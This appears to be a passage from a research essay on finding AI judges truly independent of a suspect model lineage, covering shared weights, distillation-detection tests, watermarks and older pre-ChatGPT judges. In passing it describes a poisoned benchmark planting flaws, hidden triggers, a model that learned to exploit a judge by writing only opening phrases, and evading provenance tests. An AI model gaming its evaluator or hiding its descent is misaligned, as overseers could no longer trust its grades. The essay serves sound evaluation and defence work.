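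Text from the web links models more loosely than distillation does, because it comes from many models at once and people have usually chosen or edited it. However, it reaches every developer who collects web pages, so a tester can't avoid it by choosing another company's judge. Tang and colleagues found that hidden traits can pass between unrelated models, though usually only weakly.

### Common bases, benchmarks and labellers

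Two judges with different names may also have the same starting weights. DeepSeek's six official R1-Distill models, for example, use Alibaba's Qwen or Meta's Llama as their base and were trained on answers from DeepSeek's R1. X-Coder-SFT-Qwen3-8B, a small coding model, started with weights from Qwen, and its training data combines prompts from OpenAI's o3-mini with answers from several models, including DeepSeek-R1. A shared base matters for judges because biases from pretraining can survive in a reward model, as Christian and colleagues found with Gemma and Llama.

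A shared benchmark can give two lineages the same flaw without any text passing between them. Roesner and Kohno's poisoned benchmark did this to agents running on models from two developers. Something similar could happen to judges if their developers used the same benchmark to decide which version to keep.

Developers may also hire the same labelling firm. Scale AI supplied OpenAI, Google and Meta before Meta bought a large stake in it in 2025. Several lineages could acquire the same bias if such a firm gives its workers the same instructions for every client. The same could happen if the workers quietly use one AI model to write their labels, and then the supposedly human labels would not be evidence that the lineages have separate origins.

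### Testing for shared weights

When a developer does not disclose a model's history, outsiders can look for signs of it. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) distinguishes tests for shared weights from tests that identify whose answers a model was trained on. One kind of test may link a judge to another model when the other kind does not.

If the tester has both sets of weights, comparing them directly is one option. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, describe a test that needs only the suspect's answers. Its name comes from the study of manuscripts, where scholars infer which copies descend from which by tracing inherited variants. The test works as follows:

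1. The tester gives the possible ancestor 3,000 multiple-choice questions, each with its options in several orders.
2. The tester keeps 40 questions that the ancestor gets wrong in the same way, consistently and confidently, and on which an unrelated model rarely makes that mistake.
3. The tester asks the suspect the same questions and counts how often it gives the ancestor's wrong answers.

In one example, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct gave the same answer as its base model on 39 of the 40 questions. Qwen3-1.7B, which comes from the same company but has separate weights, did so on only 10.

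Zhang and colleagues tried the test on 770 pairs of models, 98 of them related. At a setting that wrongly linked 1 percent of unrelated pairs, it detected 87.8 percent of related ones, while the best of four earlier methods detected 19.4 percent. Much of that gap came from differences in how the models received their prompts. With uniform prompts, the figures were 89.8 and 81.6 percent.

Such tests are designed to avoid false accusations, but a tester looking for an unrelated judge is more worried about missing a related model. If one in ten candidate judges descends from the suspect's base model, a clean result from Zhang and colleagues' test lowers the chance that a judge is related from 10 percent to about 1.4 percent. A clean result from the best earlier method, which detects 19.4 percent of related models, lowers it only to 8.3 percent.

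A developer who wanted to hide a model's descent could train it to answer the public questions differently. Zhang and colleagues did not test such evasion, and they warn that a match is evidence rather than proof. Keeping the questions private would make evasion harder.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) instead relies on the fact that later training examples partly overwrite the effects of earlier ones. If a developer shuffled the examples at random and recorded their order, a model descended from that training run should still show traces of the order, while an unrelated model could match it only by chance. A tester can therefore check for descent with a statistical test of independence, but only if the original developer kept the record.

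### Testing for a teacher's answers

Finding out whose answers a model learned is harder. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, had little success when they examined a student by itself, so they compared it with an earlier version. For a text y written by a possible teacher, they calculate

score = ℓ_earlier(y) − ℓ_student(y)

where ℓ is a model's average error in predicting each token. In an invented example, the error on DeepSeek-R1's text falls from 1.20 to 0.90 between the two versions, while the error on Llama's text falls from 1.10 to 1.00. R1 then scores 0.30 and Llama 0.10, so R1 is the likelier teacher.

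The method identified the correct teacher for nearly all the student models the researchers trained and for all seven existing models with a known teacher. In one experiment, 32 training examples were enough, so even brief training on a competitor's answers can leave a measurable trace.

Deciding whether any of the suspected teachers had taught a model was less reliable. The researchers tested each student on two sets of prompts, both with and without its true teacher among the candidates. They set the detection threshold using other students, either including or excluding those of the same teacher.

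| True teacher | Correct decisions, teacher included when setting the threshold | Correct decisions, teacher excluded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24 of 24 | 15 of 24 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 22 of 24 | 15 of 24 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 17 of 28 | 16 of 28 |
| All | 63 of 76 (83%) | 46 of 76 (61%) |

Guessing would be right half the time, so the test is weak against a new teacher. Under a stricter rule requiring both sets of prompts to agree, the test detected all 12 students of the first two teachers but only one of Llama's seven. Llama, the only one of the three teachers that does not reason step by step before answering, left a much fainter trace.

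Unusual instructions to the teacher also reduced accuracy. When the researchers used only R1's final answers, without its reasoning, the method never identified R1 as the teacher. This is a serious limitation because many companies hide their models' reasoning.

Rawat and colleagues also applied the method to Alibaba's QwQ-32B and found that DeepSeek-R1 was the most likely teacher among the candidates. The dates fit, because R1 came out between QwQ's preview and its final version. The researchers describe modern lineages as "heavily entangled" and call such results preliminary, partly because the candidate teachers may have learned from one another.

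A teacher's owner can make detection easier by adding a watermark, a statistical pattern in the teacher's text that students pick up. In one setting, the method in *Watermark Basins* (2026) detected every student at a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 percent, even after mild paraphrasing of the teacher's text. An earlier method that also examined only text detected 20 percent of students at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, and 13 percent after paraphrasing. Watermarks can't help with text collected before the owner added them.

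All these methods look for shared weights or traces of a teacher's text. A model that learned only from another judge's grades, as DeepSeek may have done with Claude's, has copied neither, so the tests might well miss the link. A tester mostly has to rely on the developer's records to find such a link.

### Judges from before the suspect lineage

Diversity in time avoids much of this uncertainty. Wheeler argues that an old compiler is unlikely to contain a trigger for a compiler written after it. Likewise, an old judge can't have learned from a lineage that began later, and an attacker could hardly have given it a flaw that targets a model whose habits nobody yet knew. A model's name is easier to guess in advance than its habits, so the tester should remove names from the answers.

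Wheeler notes an exception in which someone who controls a newer compiler's source code and knows an old compiler's triggers could write the new source to activate them. With AI judges, this can happen unintentionally. If a developer trains a new model against an old judge, training may produce answers that exploit the judge's weaknesses, as in the experiment where a model learned to write only opening phrases. The developer should therefore use the old judge only to check the new model, not to train it.

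The argument also assumes that the files are as old as claimed. Wheeler recommends protecting original copies, comparing copies kept by different people, and using more than one kind of cryptographic hash. Testers can do all this with published weights. If a company offers an old model only through its own servers, outsiders can't confirm that the weights are unchanged, and the company may withdraw the model.

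How old the judge must be depends on when the suspect's lineage began. For a lineage that began in 2025, a judge from early 2024 is old enough, even if it was trained on some AI-written text. Cohere's Command R, whose weights the company published in March 2024, is one candidate. In Verga and colleagues' test, it agreed well with human annotators when it compared answers with a reference. That is good enough for simple checks, but it is little evidence of how the model would handle long proofs or large programs.

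Detecting a flaw that goes back to the first widely used chatbots would require a judge that predates them. Meta's OPT and the international BLOOM project's main model, each with about 175 billion parameters, predate ChatGPT, which was released in November 2022. The Pythia models came out in 2023, but they were trained on the Pile, a text collection published in 2020, when very little web text was AI-written. All of these are base models, which continue a text rather than follow instructions. A developer would have to train them on human examples of grading before using them as judges, and they would probably still judge difficult work poorly.

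A developer could also train a new judge on web pages archived before 2023. It could be larger than Pythia and use better training methods, but it would lack knowledge of later events and software. Because its weights would be new, the age of its text would not rule out tampering during training. The developer would also need people to write the instructions and labels, or the judge would inherit from whichever model wrote them.

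### What a developer would have to disclose

Before a tester could count K as unrelated to a suspect lineage, K's developer would have to disclose:

- the weights K started from, back to the first base model, with dates and file hashes;
- every model whose answers, token probabilities or verdicts went into K's training, including any that selected or rewrote data;
- the date of the newest web text in K's training data, and how the developer filtered out AI-written pages;
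- the labelling firms, their rules on using AI, and the benchmarks that decided which version to keep;
- an earlier version of K, so that outsiders can test the other claims.
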